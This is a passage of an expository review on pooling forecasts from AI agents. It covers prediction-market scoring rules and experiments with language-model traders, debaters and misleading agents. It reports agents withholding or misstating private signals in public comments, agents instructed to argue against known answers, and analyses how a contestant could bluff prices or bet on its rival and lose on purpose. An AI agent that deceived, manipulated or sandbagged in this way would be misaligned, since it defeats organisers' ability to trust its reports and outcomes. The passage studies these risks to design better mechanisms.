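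**Training.** Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated branching dialogues in which two small models argued about trivia, and scored each reply by how many right answers followed from it. They then trained models on a balanced mix of cases, some of which called for resisting a wrong argument and others for accepting a right one. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on new dialogues of both kinds:

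| Training | Kept the right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the largest model only to resist persuasion nearly eliminated its ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help that model keep right answers, although it did help the two smaller ones. Balanced training improved both abilities in the two Llama models, but lowered Mistral-7B's score for accepting corrections by about six points.

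The trained model seems to have learned to compare how plausible the two answers are by its own estimate. The probabilities it assigned to them predicted almost perfectly whether it would switch, while the confidence expressed in the messages didn't matter. This works for trivia, where the model often has partial information about the answer. It should help much less with a rival's private preparation, because the model has no information about it. An organiser also can't retrain a contestant that belongs to somebody else.

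**Ignoring a rival's bare number.** The forecasts of contestants A and B from the start, 75% and 20%, pool to 43% when both are honest. If B is honest but A ignores it and stays at 75%, A's expected Brier score is worse by (0.75 − 0.43)² = 0.10. If B is bluffing and A moves to 43%, A's expected score is worse by the same amount. Ignoring B is therefore better than trusting it completely only if B is more likely to be bluffing than honest. If both are equally likely, A does best by stating 59%, halfway between 43% and 75%, which reduces its expected loss from 0.05 to 0.03.

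Current agents may lose less than this by ignoring bare numbers, since InfoDelphi's agents gained nothing from seeing honest peers' probabilities without the reasons behind them. They would probably lose more by ignoring the reasons too. When the two honest debaters in *CRAwDAD* disagreed, debate was far more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. A contestant can reasonably give its rival's number little weight at first, and more once the rival supplies evidence that somebody can check.

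## Replacing discussion with a market

In a prediction market, agents have to back their forecasts with money, whereas in a conversation they can bluff at little risk. Traders buy and sell shares that pay £1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so an agent that gives the event a 75% chance should be willing to pay up to 75p for a share. The latest price serves as the group's forecast, and agents can learn from each other by watching it change.

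Ideal reasoners with the same prior can't both expect to profit from a bet against each other, so a market between them needs money from outside. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market scoring rule, which combines a scoring rule that rewards one person for an honest estimate with a betting market that draws a single estimate from many people. An automatic market maker trades with anyone at any time and moves the price after each trade. It supplies the outside money by accepting a limited loss.

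### How the logarithmic market scoring rule works

The organiser posts an opening price. Each agent can replace the current price with its own, and once the outcome is known, it receives the difference between the score of its price and the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic version, an agent that moves the price from p₀ to p₁ earns

- b ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens,
- b ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't,

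where b sets the size of the stakes. The agent makes the change by buying shares. If traders hold Y shares that pay when the event happens and N shares that pay when it doesn't, the price of a Yes share is e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)), which rises with every Yes share they buy.

Suppose contestant A estimates its chance of winning at 75%, the opening price is 0.50, and b is £100. A buys about 110 shares for £69 to move the price to 0.75. It gains £41 if it wins and loses the £69 if it doesn't, so its expected profit is £13.

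To see why A stops at 0.75, write q for its belief. Its expected profit is

b [q ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))],

and the slope of this with respect to p₁ is b(q − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₁)). The slope is positive while the price is below q and negative above it, so profit peaks at p₁ = q. At a price of 0.60, A can still buy for 60p something it values at 75p. At 0.80 it would be overpaying. The opening price p₀ doesn't appear in the slope, so A should stop at 0.75 wherever the market began.

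Contestant B can then infer A's evidence from the price, as it did from A's announcement in the ideal exchange, and move the price to 0.43. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, points out that such markets generalise the dialogues of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, but give traders a reason to care what they announce.

Each trader's profit is b times the reduction in log loss from the previous price to their own. When these profits are added up, the intermediate prices cancel, so the organiser pays the traders b times the reduction in log loss from the opening price to the final one. If she opens at 0.50 with b at £100, she can't lose more than 100 × ln 2, or about £69, however many agents trade. If the final price is worse than the opening one, the traders pay her.

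An agent that expects to trade again might hide its evidence at first, let others trade on a wrong price, and move the price to its belief later. Ostrovsky reviews two earlier results on when this is profitable. If the traders' evidence is independent once the outcome is known, as in the example with A and B, always trading to one's belief is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by deviating if the others don't. If the pieces of evidence are independent before the outcome is known and together determine it, always trading to one's belief generally isn't an equilibrium. A contest in which two sides prepare separately and the combination of their plans decides the winner looks more like the second case.

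### When prices must pool all the information

Ostrovsky proved that if a security is separable, its price converges in every equilibrium to the value that someone with all the traders' information would expect. Traders who hide evidence can delay this convergence but can't prevent it. The result holds for any finite number of traders, any opening price and any common prior.

A security is not separable if, for some shared belief and some price, every trader expects it to be worth exactly that price whatever the trader has seen, even though its value is still uncertain. The matching coins are an example, so nobody would have a reason to trade on them. A security that pays in only one of the possible states is always separable, and so is one whose value is the sum of the traders' signals.

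The theorem makes the strong assumptions that traders start from the same prior, care only about expected profit, know how everyone's information divides up the possible states, and draw every valid inference from every trade. It also assumes infinitely many opportunities to trade before the market closes. Ostrovsky needs a further condition to show that, with several strategic traders and a finite number of rounds, the price gets arbitrarily close to the right value as the number of rounds increases.

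### Three traders and three signals

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can do this. Three agents took turns trading on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three signals, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. Each signal was equally likely to be yes or no. Each agent had £1,000 and knew which signals each trader could see and how the signals determined the answer. The prompts also listed how far various trades would move the price, so poor arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

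Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026, then another 1,728 in which the agents first read what the earlier ones had shown, and 576 in April with stronger models. That makes 4,076 in all. The January teams drew on eight models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash. Some teams consisted of three copies of one model and others mixed several. There were four arrangements of the signals:

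| Structure | Each trader sees | The answer is Yes if | Actual signals | Ideal price after each trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own signal | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | Its own signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | Its own signal | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

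All four securities are separable, and traders who always move the price to their belief would reach the right answer in three rounds.

In the easy structure, trader 1 sees a yes. The answer will be Yes unless both of the other signals are no, which has a probability of one quarter, so trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. If its signal had been no, it would have moved the price to 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell from the price that trader 1 saw a yes. Its own signal is also yes, so the answer must be Yes whatever trader 3's signal is, and trader 2 moves the price to 1.

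The very hard structure takes more work. Call the signals a, b and c. All three are yes, so the right answer is No.

1. Trader 1 sees that b and c are yes. Exactly two signals are yes only if a is no, so it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set 0 if b and c had both been no, since two yeses would then be impossible. Everyone now knows that at least one of b and c is yes.
2. Trader 2 sees that a and c are yes. It can't tell whether b is, so it leaves the price at 0.50. If c had been no, trader 2 would have known from the first step that b was yes, and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. Its decision not to move shows everyone that c is yes.
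3. Trader 3 sees that a and b are yes, and has just learned that c is too. All three signals are yes, so it moves the price to 0.

Trader 3 has to learn from a price that doesn't move. If the market also opened at 0.50, the first two ideal traders wouldn't trade. If trader 3 misses this one inference, the market stays at 0.50. No one else can correct the price, because trader 1 still doesn't know a and trader 2 still doesn't know b.

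The structure is a version of a well-known puzzle in which three girls see each other's hats but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none of the messages the agents wrote while trading showed that they recognised it.

### How accurate the prices were

The median January market gave the right outcome a probability of almost 1 in the easy and medium structures, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one. Here is how often the final price was right, uninformative or badly wrong, with January's figures before April's:

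| Structure | Within 0.1 of the truth | Within 0.1 of 0.50 | More than 0.9 from the truth | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% → 80.6% | 3.9% → 0% | 5.8% → 0% | 0.09 → 0.01 |
| Medium | 69.3% → 100% | 4.6% → 0% | 15.2% → 0% | 0.19 → 0.00 |
| Hard | 44.0% → 51.4% | 8.3% → 8.3% | 26.4% → 18.8% | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Very hard | 18.7% → 16.7% | 37.6% → 66.0% | 30.3% → 10.4% | 0.44 → 0.29 |

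Some markets went badly wrong, which the medians don't show. The mean Brier score over all the January markets in the table was 0.266. The opening prices, which Galanis set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 without using the signals, scored 0.274, so trading improved the average score by less than 0.01. Always forecasting 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

The April teams used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had a perfect record in the medium structure, but that structure barely requires learning from prices, because trader 3 has the last turn in every market and sees a no, which settles the answer by itself. The hard structure has the same rule and the same first two ideal prices, but trader 3 sees a yes and has to infer what both of the others saw. Only 51.4% of April markets with this structure were near the right price. The seven-point improvement over January is about one and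 a half standard errors, even ignoring that the markets came from only a few teams, so it may be due to chance.

Some of the successes in the hard structure may also have been luck. Galanis used only one combination of signals for each structure, so an agent that bought Yes shares whenever it saw a yes would have pushed the price the right way in the hard structure and the wrong way in the very hard one. The weakest teams roughly followed this pattern, with prices rising to about 0.75 in both structures, although the answer was Yes in the hard one and No in the very hard one. Varying the signals within each structure would reveal this behavior.

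In the very hard structure, stronger models didn't find the answer more often, but they left the price near 0.50 instead of being confidently wrong. This greatly improved the Brier score, from 0.44 to 0.29, although a reader can't learn the answer from a price of 0.50. The four most capable January teams had already made most of this change, with 56.2% of their markets near 0.50 and 9.0% badly wrong. The pattern is consistent with agents that get the first two steps of the ideal sequence right and miss the third.

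Galanis compares this limit with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The closest of these used a version of the same puzzle, while others used different games, such as guessing games. The April models are no longer the strongest available.

### What made no detectable difference

Galanis also varied whether traders could post public comments, whether their prompts told them to maximise profit over the current round or over all rounds, and whether the market ran for three, six or nine rounds. None of these had a detectable average effect on accuracy. He measured accuracy by log loss, and a minority of very inaccurate markets dominated the mean. The January mean was 5.2, while the median was 0.09. A market that ended at exactly 0 when the answer was Yes scored 34.5, the highest loss he allowed.

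The mean log loss of 5.2 probably exaggerates the errors. January traders lost £46 each on average, whereas ideal traders would have gained £25. Three losses of £46 make £138 per market, which corresponds to a mean log loss of about 2.1 under the scoring rule. The recorded mean is most likely higher because the records round extreme prices to 0 or 1.

With that caution, here is what the tests could have detected:

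- **Comments** lowered the log loss by 0.19 relative to the average of the two conditions, with a standard error of 0.32. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8, which means a gap of 1.6 between markets with and without comments. It could have missed a useful improvement. The main analysis also estimates one effect for all four structures together, so comments might have helped in some and not in others.
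- **Longer trading** lowered it by 1.8 for six rounds and 0.6 for nine, compared with three, and the study could detect effects of about 2. In the hard structure, log loss exceeded 20 in 25.7% of markets with three rounds, 11.8% with six and 18.1% with nine. A moderate benefit from a second turn remains possible.
- **Strategic prompting** changed it by 0.05. In the hard structure, the test on the typical market couldn't have detected even a complete correction of its error. Galanis considers the same test informative in the very hard structure.

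The theory predicts that none of these features will matter, because every market should reach the right price. When the markets don't reach it, finding no effect doesn't support the theory. Agents that follow no long-term plan will also trade the same way with or without a prompt to follow one.

The opening price mattered only in the very hard structure, where the right price was 0 and markets that opened closer to it had worse failures. A possible explanation is that an ideal first trader moves an opening price of 0.3 up to 0.5, which looks like a purchase of Yes, and a naive second trader takes the direction of the trade as evidence and buys more. If so, an organiser should open the market at the price she expects uninformed agents to consider right, so that trades in either direction reveal new information.

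More capable teams had fewer disastrous markets, but their typical market was no better. Telling agents about the results of earlier markets didn't detectably improve accuracy.

### What the traders told each other

The comments should have made the very hard structure trivial to solve. If trader 1 truthfully writes that both of the signals it can see are yes, each of the other traders knows all three signals and can work out the answer. But a trader earns money by moving the price before others do, so it has a reason to withhold what it knows. InfoDelphi's agents, whose forecasts improved when they read each other's rationales, had no such incentive to withhold information.

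Galanis compared each public comment with the same agent's private reasoning. Public comments averaged 40 words and private reasoning 84, and the public comments were shorter on average in 99% of markets. He calls this hoarding information, but length is weak evidence of that, because reasoning naturally takes more words than a conclusion. He also ran a more useful, direct check, in which Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each comment revealed, withheld or misstated the trader's signal. The same model was also used for some of the traders, so its ratings could favour some teams.

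By this measure, candour rose in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The odds of a less truthful comment were 39% to 49% lower than in round 1, compared with 8% to 19% lower in rounds 4, 5, 7 and 8. At first sight the traders were sensibly waiting until secrecy had stopped being worth anything, since a market could end after three, six or nine rounds. Their timing doesn't fit such a plan:

- In a nine-round market, round 6 ends nothing. The agent trading then has another turn in round 9 and should still protect its signal, yet candour rose sharply.
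- Trader 1 makes its last trade in round 4 of a six-round market, and trader 2 in round 5. Candour costs them nothing at that point, but they became little or no more candid.

Rounds 3, 6 and 9 are all trader 3's turns, so the pattern may come from its position rather than the round numbers. Either way, the agents didn't base what they revealed on how many turns they had left. Agents that had read the earlier findings, including the finding that comments made no difference to accuracy, had 2.4 times the odds of making a less truthful comment.

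An organiser who wants both the incentive of a market and the benefit of shared evidence could require each agent to disclose its evidence before it can trade. Nobody appears to have tested this with language-model agents.

### Markets and debates with misleading agents

Begin and colleagues, who found that copies of one model made strongly correlated errors, also compared a market with a debate while replacing honest agents with misleading ones. All ten agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B and answered questions with two options. Each agent had to work out the correct answer, then bet or argue for it if honest and against it if misleading.

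| Honest and misleading agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Guessing gives 50%, and one honest agent on its own got 70.2%. Debate did better than the market while most agents were honest, but fell below guessing when nine in ten were not. The two results differ clearly only in the last row. The paper also gives the first row's figure of 67.6% ± 5.2 for a market with no misleading agents, so one of the two labels may be wrong, which makes the first row less certain.

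The market's steadiness is hard to interpret. If each misleading agent had reliably bet against its own best guess, it would have been right about 30% of the time, and nine of them should have pulled the market's accuracy far below 50%. Two features of the experiment may have prevented this.

Traders kept their winnings over a run of 50 questions, so an agent that kept backing wrong answers ran out of money and an honest one gained influence. In effect, the market weighted agents by their track records, using an answer key to update the weights after every question. The debate had no such weighting, and a market on a single question wouldn't either, because the honest agent would have had no earlier questions on which to build up winnings.

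The misleading agents may also have been bad at misleading. The errors of two honest agents had a correlation of 0.70. If the misleading agents had always chosen the opposite of what an honest agent would, their errors should have had a correlation of about −0.70 with those of honest agents. The measured correlation was −0.33, so they often ended up on the right side.

The trades also did not reveal beliefs as the theory assumes, because a fixed rule decided each bet. If an agent's stated confidence exceeded the price of its answer, it spent a fraction of its wealth equal to the gap. An agent that was 95% confident at a price of 0.50 would spend $45 of its $100 and move the price only to about 0.68. The final price was closer to a wealth-weighted average of the agents' beliefs than to any one agent's belief.

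Begin and colleagues argue that a market also deters manipulation, because pushing the price away from a strong consensus becomes steadily more expensive. They added a rule under which misleading agents skipped a bet once the price of the true answer passed 0.65. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2% with nine misleading agents, and from 55.2% to 77.2% with eight. But the researchers' program enforced the rule by using the answer key to cancel nearly half of the bets, so the agents didn't choose to hold back. A participant determined to mislead would have no reason to adopt a rule that made the market more accurate.

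### A trader with more money than the rest

Persistent wealth can also help a manipulator who starts out rich. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market in which 100 informed bettors faced one wealthy trader with a fixed, mistaken valuation. The bettors were simple programs following equations, not language models, and the price adjusted to the balance of buy and sell orders instead of following a scoring rule.

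The wealthy trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Smart and colleagues approximate the size of the error as the trader's share of the money times its misvaluation. If the trader holds 40% of the money and overrates a candidate's chances by 10 points, the price ends up about 4 points too high. Well-informed bettors profited from correcting the error. When bettors based their own beliefs heavily on the market price, the error lasted longer and the price could oscillate, but mild herding made little difference.

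In a market between two contestants who each hold half the money, the approximation implies that a contestant trading as if its chances were 40 points better than they are would move the price by 20 points, provided its rival knew the right value and traded on it. The rival usually doesn't know the right value, and there is no crowd of informed bettors to profit by correcting the price.

### When the traders also decide the outcome

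In Galanis's experiment, the three signals determined the answer before trading began, and no trader could change it. The state of the world in Ostrovsky's model is also fixed before trading, and traders can't change it. Contestants, however, can still change their plans, and they may care more about what they could gain from the contest than about their trading profits.

In the earlier market, B knows that the pooled evidence gives A a 43% chance. B could push the price further, to 0.20, hoping that A will withdraw. With b at £100, this lowers B's expected trading profit by about £13, so the bluff is worth trying if B values its effect on A at more than £13. A neutral trader with the same evidence could expect to earn that £13 by moving the price back. A can't safely do so, because it doesn't have B's evidence and can't tell whether B is bluffing or has strong evidence against A.

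The organiser could make bluffing more expensive by raising the stakes, but that would also increase what a contestant could earn by betting on its rival and losing on purpose. From a price of 0.50, B could move A's price to 0.99 and collect £68 by losing, which would pay better than winning a £50 prize. Raising b to £1,000 would make the bluff cost about £134, but it would also let B earn £683 by losing.

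Prices can also bring about the result they forecast. If B sees a price of 0.80 on A and prepares less as a result, A becomes more likely to win, and the market looks accurate even if nobody had any evidence when the price first rose. Smart and colleagues raise the same concern, which they regard as unresolved, about elections, where voters see market prices in the news. To measure the effect in contests between agents, an organiser would have to randomly choose which contestants see the price.

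If contestants can buy shares only in themselves, they can't profit from losing. But a contestant that discovers a weakness in its own preparation can then only stop buying, so the evidence its rival most needs never reaches the market.
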